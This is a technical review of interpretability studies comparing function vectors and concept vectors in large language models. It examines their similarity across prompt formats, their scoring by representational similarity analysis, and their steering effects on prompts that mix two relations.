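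*From Stories to Features* comes closest to a test across formats. Its vectors are differences between stories that show a concept and matched stories that show its opposite. The researchers put the same stories into five wrappers, from bare text to a chat in which the user asks for the story. Across wrappers, the vectors for a concept had mean similarities of about 0.90 to 0.98 in three models. The wrapper is the same on both sides of each difference, so its own contribution cancels, and the remaining variation comes from the wrapper's interaction with the concept. This variation was largest for concepts about how a response is written, such as verbosity, and smallest for contrasts such as comforting and tormenting.

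These similarities are far higher than those of the function vectors, but the change of format was also much smaller. A wrapper leaves the story intact, and the researchers averaged over the story's own tokens, whereas function vectors come from the last token of prompts that set different tasks. The study shows that subtraction can work across formats, but not how much of a function vector would remain after it.

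### The argument from shared heads

Opiełka and colleagues anticipate part of this objection when they discuss the three heads of Llama 70B that matter in all three formats but whose outputs were still nearly orthogonal across question types. They allow that these heads could encode the abstract task and the format in superposition, as overlapping directions in one space. But they argue that if the linear representation hypothesis holds, and models represent concepts as directions in their activations, a shared concept should occupy a consistent linear subspace that cosine similarity can detect. They conclude that any abstract representation in these heads "is not linearly accessible in a format-invariant way".

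A shared concept should occupy the same subspace, but the whole vectors can still have low similarity. In the worked example, the first coordinate is 1 for antonyms and 0 for synonyms in both formats, so a linear readout of that coordinate alone would identify antonyms perfectly in either format. The relation is therefore linearly accessible and invariant to format, but the cosine similarity is 0.1 because it also depends on the other coordinates.

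Near-orthogonal vectors don't imply orthogonal subspaces either. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) describe multiple-choice prompts as occupying "a subspace that is orthogonal to open-ended items". In the worked example, subtracting the synonym vector from the antonym vector gives (1, −1, 0, 0) in both formats, so the two subspaces share a direction.

The shared heads' outputs for different relations were also very similar within multiple-choice prompts, which Opiełka and colleagues attribute to the "shared MC structure". Outputs that combine a large format component with a small relation-specific one would show this similarity. Centring the three heads' outputs would show whether the relation-specific component is the same in open-ended prompts.

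### Patching activations from one format into another

Opiełka and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on cosine similarity. They used cross-format activation patching in Llama 70B, with clean prompts in one format and corrupted prompts in another, because patching within one format might have favoured format-specific heads. For each pair of formats, the table gives the highest average indirect effect (AIE) of any head and how many of the top five heads are also among the top five by the standard method.

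| Activations from | Patched into | Highest AIE | Heads in common with standard top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple-choice | Open-ended English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Multiple-choice | Open-ended French | 0.12 | 4 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple-choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple-choice | 0.01 | 1 |

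The most relevant result is for multiple-choice prompts, where one head's average output raised the probability of the correct English word by an average of 23 percentage points. The correct next token in those prompts was a letter, and averaging over many questions leaves little trace of any particular answer. So multiple-choice activations contain some information about the task that the model can use in an open-ended prompt. Opiełka and colleagues accept this and describe function vectors as "causally effective even across formats".

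It is less clear whether the information is specific to antonyms. A corrupted antonym prompt still indicates that the answer should be a word, and a patch that conveyed only "give a word related to the query" might raise the probability of the antonym. Patching in the multiple-choice average for plurals instead would be a useful control. If that also produced a gain near 0.23, most of the effect would not be specific to antonyms.

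Patching in the other direction had almost no effect. This could be because multiple choice requires extra steps, since identifying the task as antonyms isn't enough to determine which letter to write. There may also have been little room for improvement, since a model can succeed by picking the only related option even when the examples are corrupted. The highest AIE for patching multiple-choice activations into multiple-choice prompts would help distinguish these explanations, but all six comparisons are between different formats.

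Later layers can respond in the same way to quite different vectors, so even a relation-specific gain would not prove that the formats share a direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) made steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they performed about equally well. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) cites an experiment by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner that found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors with the same effect on behaviour. Nadaf's own results suggest that cosine similarity barely improves predictions of whether a vector will transfer to a new template.

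*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from tests of five traits in two models that a vector's effect on behaviour alone can't establish which concept it represents, because orthogonal changes to the vector could leave that effect the same. The gain of 0.23 could therefore come from a relation component that both formats share, or from two unrelated directions that the later layers treat alike. Unlike patching, centring can distinguish between these two explanations.

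### What centring might find

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have reported this test, which subtracts each format's average from function vectors before comparing them. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) come fairly close in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They subtract the output predicted by a head's average behaviour over a corpus from its actual output, and find that the remainder works as a function vector. Choosing heads by the size of this remainder gave about the same accuracy as choosing them by patching. The subtraction might remove some of the format, such as the typical effect of ending on an opening bracket, but they did not design it to remove the effect of a list of options.

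Two other papers apply the same three-part decomposition to different questions. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) splits the activations at the last token into an average, additive terms and interactions. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) measures the interaction's share of the explained variance to test whether the effects of the task and the current token are additive.

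The most informative precedent is *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which studied 78 English words that can be nouns or verbs, such as "walk", in six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It decomposed the models' representations into a part for the word, a part for its grammatical class, and an interaction between the two. The word corresponds to the relation in a steering vector, and the class to the format. The word accounted for 66 to 85 percent of the variation among the averaged representations, the class for 4 to 8 percent, and the interaction for 10 to 25 percent. The interaction was almost absent at the input and grew through the layers.

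The interaction also contained information about the class. Houghton and colleagues removed the word part and the shared noun–verb direction, then trained a classifier on what was left. In the largest Pythia model, the classifier distinguished noun uses from verb uses with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If function vectors have a similar structure, they will contain both a shared "antonym" component and a version of it specific to each format, and the centred similarity will fall between 0 and 1.

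A small interaction would not show that the model treats "antonym in multiple-choice form" as a unit. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages. When a language had no interaction, the nonlinear networks still developed a detectable one in 45 percent of runs, against the 5 percent expected from false alarms. These interactions were tiny, but they suggest that some interaction comes from the network's nonlinearity rather than from the task.

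Percentages of variance can also overstate what is shared. If the antonym vectors from two formats had nothing in common after centring, their average would still not be zero, and the decomposition would attribute that average to the relation. With two formats and vectors of equal length, the relation part would account for half of the variation that remains after centring. The same applies to the word part in Houghton's study, which had two classes. Centred cosine similarity is easier to interpret because it would be 0 if the vectors had nothing in common.

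Centring removes most of each vector's length, so noise that hardly affected the original similarity could greatly reduce the new one. Houghton and colleagues dealt with noise by splitting their data in half and keeping only what was consistent across both halves, and the same approach would work with the 50 prompts per dataset here. Centring also changes the similarity expected between unrelated relations. With seven relations at right angles and of equal length, it moves the similarity between different relations from 0 to −1/6, because each subtracted average contains a seventh of every relation.

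A centred similarity near 1 would be strong evidence that the vectors share a relation part. A value near 0 would be harder to interpret. The vectors could still be equivariant, related by a rotation that is the same for every relation. Or the model might have answered the multiple-choice questions by picking the only related word, in which case those vectors would contain little about the antonym relation.

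## Are there attention heads that represent a relation regardless of format?

Centring is a way to remove the format from a function vector. Opiełka and colleagues instead looked for other attention heads whose outputs are already similar whenever two prompts show the same relation. They found some and called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. The heads that rank highest on this similarity differ from those that rank highest under activation patching.

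### Scoring a head by how it groups prompts

They found these heads with representational similarity analysis (RSA), a technique from cognitive neuroscience. They used it to give every head a concept score in three steps.

1. Run all the prompts and record the head's output at the last token of each. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs, which gives a similarity matrix for that head.
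2. Make a second matrix of the same size, called the design matrix. Enter 1 for each pair of prompts that show the same relation and 0 for every other pair, whatever their formats.
3. Compute Spearman's correlation between the two matrices, counting each pair of prompts once.

Spearman's correlation is an ordinary correlation computed on the ranks of the values, with tied values given their average rank. A head gets a high score if its most similar pairs are the ones that share a relation. The format score is computed the same way, but with a design matrix that has a 1 for each pair that shares a question type (open-ended or multiple-choice).

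With four prompts, covering two relations in two formats, there are six pairs. The next table gives made-up similarities for three heads.

| Pair of prompts | Same relation? | Relation head | Format head | Mixed head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Category open-ended, category multiple-choice | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Antonym open-ended, category open-ended | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
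| Antonym multiple-choice, category multiple-choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Antonym open-ended, category multiple-choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Category open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Concept score** | | **1** | **−0.5** | **0** |

In the design matrix, the two ones share rank 5.5 and the four zeros share rank 2.5. The relation head's similarities have the same ranks, so its score is 1. The format head's similarities have rank 5.5 for the two same-format pairs and 2.5 for the other four. Subtracting the average rank of 3.5 gives deviations of +2 and −1. Multiplying the format head's deviation by the design matrix's for each pair gives −2 four times and +1 twice, for a total of −6. Dividing by 12, the sum of squared deviations for either set of ranks, gives a score of −0.5.

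The mixed head has the same similarities as the earlier example, where every vector was the sum of a relation part of length 1 and a format part of length 3. Its relation part is identical in both formats, yet its concept score is 0. So a head can have a low concept score, or a low cosine similarity, and still have a shared representation of the relation.

Similarities almost never tie in real data, which lowers the highest possible score. If a fraction p of the pairs share a relation, a head that ranked all of those pairs above all the others would score about √(3p(1−p)). With seven relations and 1,050 prompts, p is 0.14 and the maximum score is about 0.60. This maximum isn't in the paper, but it follows from the definition of the score. Scores from studies with different numbers of relations therefore aren't directly comparable.

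### What concept vectors look like

To build a concept vector, Opiełka and colleagues ranked all of a model's heads by concept score and summed the outputs of the top few. For the similarity matrices, they used as many heads as for the function vectors, so in the two smaller models a concept vector is the output of a single head.

In all four models, and for every number of heads tested, concept vectors had higher concept scores and lower format scores than function vectors. The higher concept scores are unsurprising, because the heads were chosen for their concept scores. The lower format scores are more informative, since format scores were not directly used to choose the heads. In Llama 70B, the concept vectors also grouped visibly by relation across all three formats, even when the multiple-choice answers were words instead of letters.

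The grouping isn't perfect. Concept vectors from the same format type had a mean cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.90 for function vectors. By the same arithmetic as before, same-format pairs with different relations must average at least about 0.48. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that concept vectors retain some information about the format. Part of the 0.55 could also come from something common to prompts in every format. Measuring the similarity between vectors that differ in both relation and format would show how much.

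### Overlap with the function-vector heads

The paper describes the two sets of heads as "largely disjoint". To judge this, we need to know how much overlap to expect by chance. If two methods each pick K of a model's N heads at random, the expected overlap is K²/N, because each head in the first set has a K/N chance of being in the second. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers of 32 heads for the smaller Llama and 80 layers of 64 for the larger. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 28 layers of 28 heads for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 80 layers of 64 for the 72-billion one.

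| Model | Heads (N) | Shared in top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Expected in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2.0 |

No model has a head in both top fives, so the same few heads don't do both jobs. But two unrelated rankings would almost always have no overlap there either, since the expected overlap is at most 0.03 heads. Among the top 100, the overlap is about three times the chance level in three models and more than six times in the fourth, all significantly above chance by the paper's own test. A head that ranks high on one measure is therefore more likely than average to rank high on the other, and "disjoint" is accurate only for the top five.

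The shared heads don't necessarily do both jobs. Most heads have a patching effect close to zero, so those near the bottom of a top 100 may have almost no effect. The two kinds of head also occur at similar depths, while the chance estimate K²/N assumes that every layer is equally likely. If both methods selected heads only from the same third of the layers, chance alone would give overlaps of about 29, 6, 38 and 6. That would explain the overlap in every model except the larger Qwen. Comparing the two rankings within each layer would show whether any overlap remains after controlling for depth.

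### Relations with no such heads

Opiełka and colleagues (2025) had already built concept vectors for the two Llama models, using the top three heads and three "verbal" relations: antonym, category and translation. The similarity between vectors for the same relation averaged 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The best head had a concept score of 0.75, and the highest possible score with three relations is about 0.82. A head that grouped prompts by relation within each question type, but not between the two types, would score about 0.45, so at least one head in this smaller study clearly grouped prompts by relation across question types.

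The grouping depended on the number of worked examples. With one example, the vectors in Llama 70B grouped by surface features, as function vectors do. The largest change came with the second example, and the concept score levelled off at about five, as did accuracy. The vectors could also group with the right relation when the model answered wrongly. In the open-ended prompts (168 correct and 132 incorrect answers), an error did not mean that the model had failed to identify the task. Opiełka and colleagues concluded that the heads behave like feature detectors, and that later layers may or may not use the information they provide.

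They found no such heads for "previous" and "next", two relations they considered more abstract. Each relation had three versions. In one, the model continued a familiar list, as in Monday → Tuesday. In the other two, the prompt was a row of letters or words mixed with dots and an asterisk, and the model had to give the nearest letter or word before or after the asterisk. No head scored above 0.16, although the highest possible score for two relations is about 0.87. The vectors grouped by the kind of list or by whether the items were letters or words.

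The larger Llama could still do the tasks, with 98 percent accuracy on the familiar lists and 62 percent on the rows with an asterisk. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that it relied on separate strategies, and that this limits how well it generalises. Their evidence comes from letter-string puzzles, such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?" Accuracy was 35 percent with the normal alphabet, 10 percent at the mildest level of shuffling, and zero at the two strongest.

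This result is weaker than the one for verbal relations because the versions differ in more than format. Recalling that Tuesday follows Monday and finding the word to the right of an asterisk are arguably two tasks that English describes with the same word, "next". The researchers also note that a model could encode "next" nonlinearly, which their method would miss. The result is still a useful contrast because it shows that RSA doesn't find high-scoring heads for every set of labels.

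### What the score can miss or mistake

A head can get a positive or even fairly high concept score without representing a relation regardless of format, because the score also counts similarity between prompts in the same format. In the 2026 study, each prompt shares its relation with 149 others, and 49 of these, about a third, also have the same format. A head that represented "antonym in multiple-choice form" and "antonym in open-ended form" as unrelated, with all its other similarities in random order, would still score about 0.20, a third of the ceiling. If it represented English and French prompts alike but kept multiple-choice prompts separate, it would score about 0.33.

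A simple fix is to compute the score only from pairs that cross formats. In the small example, that leaves the first two and last two rows of the table. The mixed head's similarities are then 0.1 for the same relation and 0 for different ones, so its score rises from 0 to 1, while a head with nothing in common between formats would score about 0. Computing this score for the function-vector heads would be another way to look for a relation part obscured by a large format part.

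In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) use a different measure across formats. Their models complete abstract patterns, such as giving B after AAABAAA, with words or symbols in place of the letters. For each head, they correlate a matrix made from the open-ended prompts with one made from the multiple-choice prompts. The average correlation was 0.40 for a group of high-scoring heads in Llama 70B. This shows only that the heads arrange the patterns similarly in both formats, so the measure is closer to a test of equivariance than of invariance. It never compares an open-ended output with a multiple-choice one, so a head could score well with two unrelated sets of directions, provided that each set separated the patterns.

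The original score can also miss specialised heads, as Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge, because it is highest for heads that group all seven relations. A head that grouped the antonym prompts perfectly but none of the other six relations would score only about a seventh of the ceiling, or 0.09. Scoring each relation separately could reveal such heads.

Low scores are also hard to interpret for a more general reason. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy and one hard. It got both right on new inputs, but the easy feature explained over half of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5 percent. In an RSA comparison, the network looked very similar to networks trained on the easy feature alone and very different from those trained on the hard one. If format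 is an easy feature and "opposite of" is a hard one, RSA could give a low concept score to a head whose relation signal matters to the model's output. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) raise this concern about their results for "previous" and "next".

Two theoretical studies support the same caution. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that functionally equivalent representations can have different similarity matrices. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds that, in deep linear networks, RSA reliably reflects what a network computes only when constraints on the representation determine a unique similarity matrix.

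High scores can mislead if something else varies along with the relation. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on pictures in which the position of one added pixel indicated the category. The networks relied on the pixel and failed without it. Yet when similar categories had pixels in nearby positions, the networks' similarity matrices matched those from human visual cortex as well as a normally trained network's did. Dujmović and colleagues mainly criticize comparisons between two complex systems, and they endorse comparing one system with a matrix built from a clear hypothesis. A design matrix for relations is built from such a hypothesis.

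The kind of word in the prompts can still confound such a matrix for these seven relations. The past-tense prompts are full of verbs in every format and language, and the plural prompts are full of nouns, so a head that tracked only the kind of word would group each of these relations across formats without representing either. Antonyms and synonyms are a better test because they use similar words. An even better test would use the same query words for several relations, so that the answer to "big" was "small" in one prompt and "large" in another.

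### Do models use these heads?

RSA shows that a head's outputs correlate with the relation, but not that anything later in the model depends on those outputs. Patching suggests that little does, since the top five concept-vector heads were never among the top five by patching effect, even when the patch came from a different format. Opiełka and colleagues offer two possible explanations of what these heads do.

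In the first account, the concept-vector heads detect the relation and the function-vector heads carry it out. This division has precedents. Researchers at Anthropic found some features that are active whenever a text mentions capital cities and others that are active just before the model names one. Other researchers describe in-context learning as an encoder that works out the task, followed by a decoder that performs it. The wrong answers in the 2025 study fit this account, because a model could detect the relation but fail to carry it out.

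In the second account, the two sets of heads don't interact, and the concept-vector heads belong to a backup circuit. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts sometimes compensate. To support this account, Opiełka and colleagues cite the lack of patching effects and the similar depths of the heads, which suggest that the two sets may work in parallel rather than in sequence.

Neither point is decisive. Patching restores one head at a time while the rest of the prompt remains corrupted. If later layers respond only when several detecting heads give matching outputs, patching any one head would have little effect, and the detectors would appear to contribute little. The heads could also work in sequence despite their similar depth, because a head in one layer can feed a head in the next.

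Pinier and colleagues tested the effect of removing heads in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They set heads' outputs to zero in order of concept score and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random heads. Removal by concept score did more damage than random removal in all 17 models, though less than removal by estimated patching effect. The extra loss from removal by concept score peaked at 20.7 percentage points, with about a fifth of the heads removed, compared with 42.6 points when an eighth were removed by patching effect.

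Heads with high concept scores therefore seem to contribute to performance on these pattern tasks, which counts against the idea that the model doesn't use them. However, a fifth of a model's heads is a large set. If the two rankings overlap as they did for verbal relations, the set would contain more function-vector heads than a random set of the same size, and these could account for some of the drop in performance. The random sets also weren't matched by layer. Pinier and colleagues write that using varied formats to compute the score "does not prove format invariance or causal use".

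Researchers could test the two accounts by removing only the top few concept-vector heads and then examining the function-vector heads' outputs. If detection feeds execution, those outputs should no longer differ between antonyms and synonyms. If the concept-vector heads are a backup, the outputs should hardly change, and the concept-vector heads should matter more once the function-vector heads are disabled.

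## What happens when vectors steer prompts that contain two competing relations?

Opiełka and colleagues added function vectors and concept vectors to prompts that illustrate two relations at once, in a test they call AmbiguousICL. Adding a head's output to a new prompt shows what that output can make the model do, whereas removing the head shows whether the model needs it. Function vectors had larger effects when they came from prompts in the same format as the test. Concept vectors had smaller effects that depended less on the format of the prompts they came from.

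### A prompt with two relations

Each test prompt contains three examples of one relation, then two examples of English-to-French translation, then a query. A conference poster by Opiełka and colleagues uses the pairs rich:poor, pretty:ugly, funny:boring, fast:rapide and strong:fort, followed by the query "start:". The answer is "end" if the model continues the opposites and "début" if it continues the translations. "Fin", French for "end", would combine the two relations.

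Without steering, the models tend to translate, even though translation has fewer examples. One likely reason is that the translation examples come last. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the function vector for a single prompt is roughly a weighted sum of contributions from each example, and that the attention heads that produce function vectors usually give more weight to later examples. In an AmbiguousICL prompt, these heads therefore probably output a mixture of "antonym" and "translate", with extra weight on "translate".

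The model's predictions can be a mixture too. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave models prompts with 20 examples of each of several tasks in random order, and the models spread their probability over the answers to more than one task. They describe this with an approximate formula:

P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

On this view, adding an antonym vector should make the antonym task more likely and translation less likely. Hendel and colleagues had already used a vector from one task to override a prompt's examples of another, but they never changed the format.

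For each relation in AmbiguousICL, Opiełka and colleagues made one vector from open-ended English prompts, one from open-ended French prompts and one from multiple-choice prompts, averaging over 50 prompts for each vector. The English vector is in-distribution because its format matches the test prompts, and the other two are out-of-distribution. They call the test "diagnostic" because a vector that encodes only the relation should have the same effect whichever format it came from. Whether the three vectors have similar effects therefore matters more than how strong any one effect is.

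The main measure is the change in the probability of the correct answer y under the first relation:

ΔP = P_after(y) − P_before(y)

If steering raises the probability of "end" from 10 to 35 percent, ΔP is 0.25. The researchers averaged ΔP over 100 prompts for each relation.

### Steering the answer to "salty"

One antonym prompt for Llama 70B ended with the query "salty". Before steering, the model gave "sa", the first token of the French "salé", a probability of 49 percent, and "sweet" 2 percent. The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most with each vector, in percentage points.

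| Vector extracted from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | sweet +56, fresh +16, bland +6 | sweet +49, fresh +8, bland +3 |
| Open-ended French | su +31, dou +27, frais +5, fade +5 | sweet +54, fresh +9, bland +3 |
| Multiple-choice English | opening bracket +53, A +1, line break +1 | sweet +35, fresh +12, bland +4 |

The three concept vectors made the same English words more likely, in nearly the same order. The vector from French prompts increased the likelihood of "sweet" slightly more than the one from English prompts. The multiple-choice vector had a weaker effect but still made "sweet" much more likely.

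The French function vector kept the relation but changed the language. "Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet", while "frais" means "fresh" and "fade" means "bland". The list is almost a translation of the one for the English function vector, and "su" and "dou" together gained 58 points. This is still a failure as measured by ΔP, because only the English word is correct. "Sweet" gained at most about 3 points, since it isn't among the five tokens with the largest gains.

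The multiple-choice function vector shows no sign of the relation. It seems to make the model begin a multiple-choice answer, which starts with an opening bracket. The vector doesn't simply reproduce the next token from its source prompts. Those prompts already end in an opening bracket, so the next token is a letter, but "A" gained only one point in the test.

The relation could still appear after the bracket. If the model went on to write "sweet" inside it, the vector would contain both a relation and a format, and the format would appear first in the output. ΔP can't detect this because it covers only one token. Generating a few more tokens would show whether the bracket is followed by an antonym, a French word or an arbitrary letter.

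### Other relations and models

Across all the relations and four models, function vectors extracted from English prompts usually produced the largest gains, and concept vectors produced smaller ones. When the vectors came from French or multiple-choice prompts, concept vectors were more likely to keep a positive effect. Function vectors often lost much of their effect, especially when extracted from multiple-choice prompts, although some were consistent for particular relations in particular models.

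The result for multiple choice is less certain than the one for language. In their 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues ran a first version of AmbiguousICL on the two Llama models, with ten examples in random order. The concept vector for antonyms worked about as well from French prompts as from English ones. But when either kind of vector came from multiple-choice prompts, it had almost no effect. They suggested that concept vectors from different formats need a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to work equally well, and that 0.7 was too low.

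The later study chose heads using seven relations instead of three, put the examples in a fixed order, and tuned the steering strength and the number of heads for good average performance across formats. Any of these changes could explain why multiple-choice concept vectors now worked. Rerunning the old prompts with the new vectors would show whether the vectors improved or the test became easier.

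To measure consistency more directly, Opiełka and colleagues compared the model's whole set of next-token probabilities after steering with two vectors for the same relation. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here q is the probability distribution over tokens after steering with the English vector, and p is the distribution after steering with the French or multiple-choice vector. The sum runs over all tokens x. The divergence is 0 if the two vectors lead to identical predictions.

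In a made-up example with three tokens, the English vector gives a probability of 0.8 to the English antonym, 0.1 to a French word and 0.1 to a bracket. A French vector that gives the same tokens 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a divergence of about 0.05 from the English vector, using natural logarithms. A multiple-choice vector that gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 has a divergence of about 1.46.

For each relation, the researchers averaged the divergence over the prompts and the five layers where the English vector had the highest ΔP. Concept vectors had lower divergence than function vectors in all four models, and the difference was greater for multiple-choice vectors than for French ones. This agrees with the "salty" example, where only the multiple-choice function vector led to a bracket.

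The measure depends partly on the size of the gains, although they describe it as independent. Two vectors with no effect would leave the model's predictions unchanged, so their divergence would be 0 and they would look perfectly consistent. Concept vectors are weaker on average, which could explain some of their advantage. It can't explain all of it, since the concept vectors for "salty" had large effects and still agreed. A fairer comparison would adjust the strengths until the English function vector and the English concept vector had the same ΔP, then compare the divergences.

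### The language of the answer

In the two larger models, function vectors from French prompts substantially raised the probability of French tokens across relations, not just for "salty", while concept vectors had almost no such effect. In the smaller models, both kinds of vector had a negligible effect.

Function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French almost as much as those from French prompts did. So these vectors contain something less specific than "answer in French". Opiełka and colleagues suggest that they carry a general signal for translation or a foreign language. The test prompt could then determine which language the model uses, because French is the only foreign language in it.

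If so, the test puts French function vectors at a greater disadvantage than some other tests would, because their foreign-language signal supports the examples that the antonym vector is supposed to override. If the competing relation were plurals, the prompt would contain no French, and a French antonym vector might well produce English antonyms. Testing Spanish function vectors would also be informative, since Spanish outputs would show that the vectors contain a specific language after all.

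Opiełka and colleagues also repeated the test with different languages. The first three examples were Spanish antonyms, such as "norte" and "sur" (north and south), and the next two were Spanish-to-English translations. For the query "vivo" (alive), the correct answer was "muerto" (dead). The in-distribution vectors came from Spanish open-ended prompts, and the out-of-distribution vectors came from English and multiple-choice prompts. Both kinds of vector had smaller effects than in the main test, but concept vectors again had the lower divergence.

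The concept vectors from English prompts made the model produce Spanish antonyms. If they had encoded "English antonym", the model would naturally have answered "dead", especially since the translation examples in the prompt had English answers. In the main test, concept vectors from French prompts led to English antonyms. In both cases, the answer's language matched the antonym examples in the prompt rather than the prompts that supplied the vector. This is the study's best evidence that concept vectors carry a relation without a language.

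However, the concept vector might make translation less likely instead of making antonyms more likely. The prompt illustrates only two relations, so in the formula from Xiong and colleagues, lowering the probability of one task would raise the share of the other. The model would then give Spanish antonyms even if the vector contained nothing about opposites. Adding the concept vector for plurals to the same prompts would test this. If the probability of the antonym rose just as much, the antonym vector would only be suppressing translation.

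### Prompts with no examples

Concept vectors do little when the prompt contains no examples. In the 2025 study, when the prompt held only a query, function vectors worked 50 percent of the time in the smaller Llama model and 58 percent in the larger one, compared with 14 and 2 percent for concept vectors. The later study also found that concept vectors had minimal effect. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already illustrates.

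A low starting probability might create the same impression. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) studied how steering combines with examples in the prompt. Most of their experiments used yes-or-no questions about personality, with up to 128 examples. They found that steering at moderate strengths adds a constant to the log-odds of a behaviour, on top of what the examples contribute. This multiplies the odds (the probability of the behaviour divided by the probability of everything else) by a fixed factor. A model built on this rule predicted held-out results with an average correlation of 0.98.

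This matters for ΔP because the same factor can produce very different gains. In the "salty" example, the English function vector raised "sweet" from 2 to 58 percent, which multiplied its odds by about 68. The English concept vector multiplied them by 51 and the multiple-choice concept vector by 29. The next table applies these factors to other starting probabilities and gives the resulting ΔP in percentage points. (Only the middle row comes from the experiment.)

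| Starting probability | Function vector, English (×68) | Concept vector, English (×51) | Concept vector, multiple-choice (×29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2% | 56 | 49 | 35 |
| 50% | 49 | 48 | 47 |

When the starting probability is 2 percent, the concept vector from multiple-choice prompts looks much weaker than the one from English prompts. At 50 percent they look almost the same, and at 0.01 percent every vector looks useless. Comparing ΔP between relations is therefore risky unless their starting probabilities are similar. Reporting the change in log-odds as well would help.

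But the starting probability can't explain why concept vectors do so much worse than function vectors on the same prompts. Under the constant-shift rule, if the function vector brought an answer to 58 percent, the concept vector should bring it to about 51 percent, but the actual figure for the larger Llama was 2 percent. The comparison is rough, because it combines one query from the later study with success rates from the earlier one, which used 100 heads for function vectors and three for concept vectors. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that concept vectors depend on something in the prompt.

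That may be information about what sort of answer to give. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often encode a task's output space (the set of possible answers), although this information alone is not enough to reconstruct a function vector. In AmbiguousICL, the antonym examples show that the answer should be a single English word. Without examples, only the vector can provide this information. The same details that make function vectors push towards French words and brackets may therefore let them work without examples. Opiełka and colleagues suggested something similar in 2025.

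One could test this by adding the antonym concept vector to a prompt that contains only examples of plurals, which would show the form of the answer without illustrating opposites. If the model produced antonyms, the vector would have introduced a relation that was not in the prompt, and its failure without examples would be due to the missing output form. If the model continued with plurals, that would support the claim that concept vectors can only strengthen a relation already in the prompt.

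Concept vectors have limited practical use because they need examples in the prompt. Someone who can put three antonym examples in a prompt can usually leave out the two translations, which would make steering unnecessary. Opiełka and colleagues recommend the two kinds of vector for different uses, with function vectors giving the strongest control when the formats match and concept vectors giving more reliable control when they don't.

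### Making the test stricter

French and multiple-choice prompts are out-of-distribution only in a limited sense, because Opiełka and colleagues chose the concept-vector heads for their consistency across these formats. It therefore isn't surprising that the resulting vectors had similar effects. But the selection did not use the model's answers, so it did not determine whether those effects would include more antonyms. A stricter test would choose the heads using only English and French open-ended prompts, then extract the vectors from multiple-choice prompts.

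The researchers also tuned the strength and number of heads on antonyms, so the other relations are a better guide than "salty" to how the method generalises. They list one setting per model for both kinds of vector, which for Llama 70B was five heads at a strength of 10. In the 2025 study, concept vectors worked best at a strength of 10 and function vectors at 1. Those function vectors summed many more heads, so the strengths aren't directly comparable, but a shared setting may suit one kind of vector better than the other. For the larger Qwen, the best strength was 15, the highest value they tried, so a higher one might have worked better. Tuning each kind of vector separately, on relations left out of the final test, would avoid these problems.

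Experiments should also vary the order of the examples and the competing relation. In AmbiguousICL, the relation to be revived always comes first, so the results can't show whether a vector strengthens that relation or counters the model's bias towards recent examples. Wang and colleagues used two arrangements in their own experiments with ambiguous examples to reduce the effect of position. Models are also biased towards some tasks regardless of how many examples are in the prompt. Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 equal numbers of examples for naming a country's capital, naming its continent and writing its name in capital letters, and it was strongly biased towards naming the capital. A vector that can override translation might therefore fail to override a relation towards which the model is more biased.

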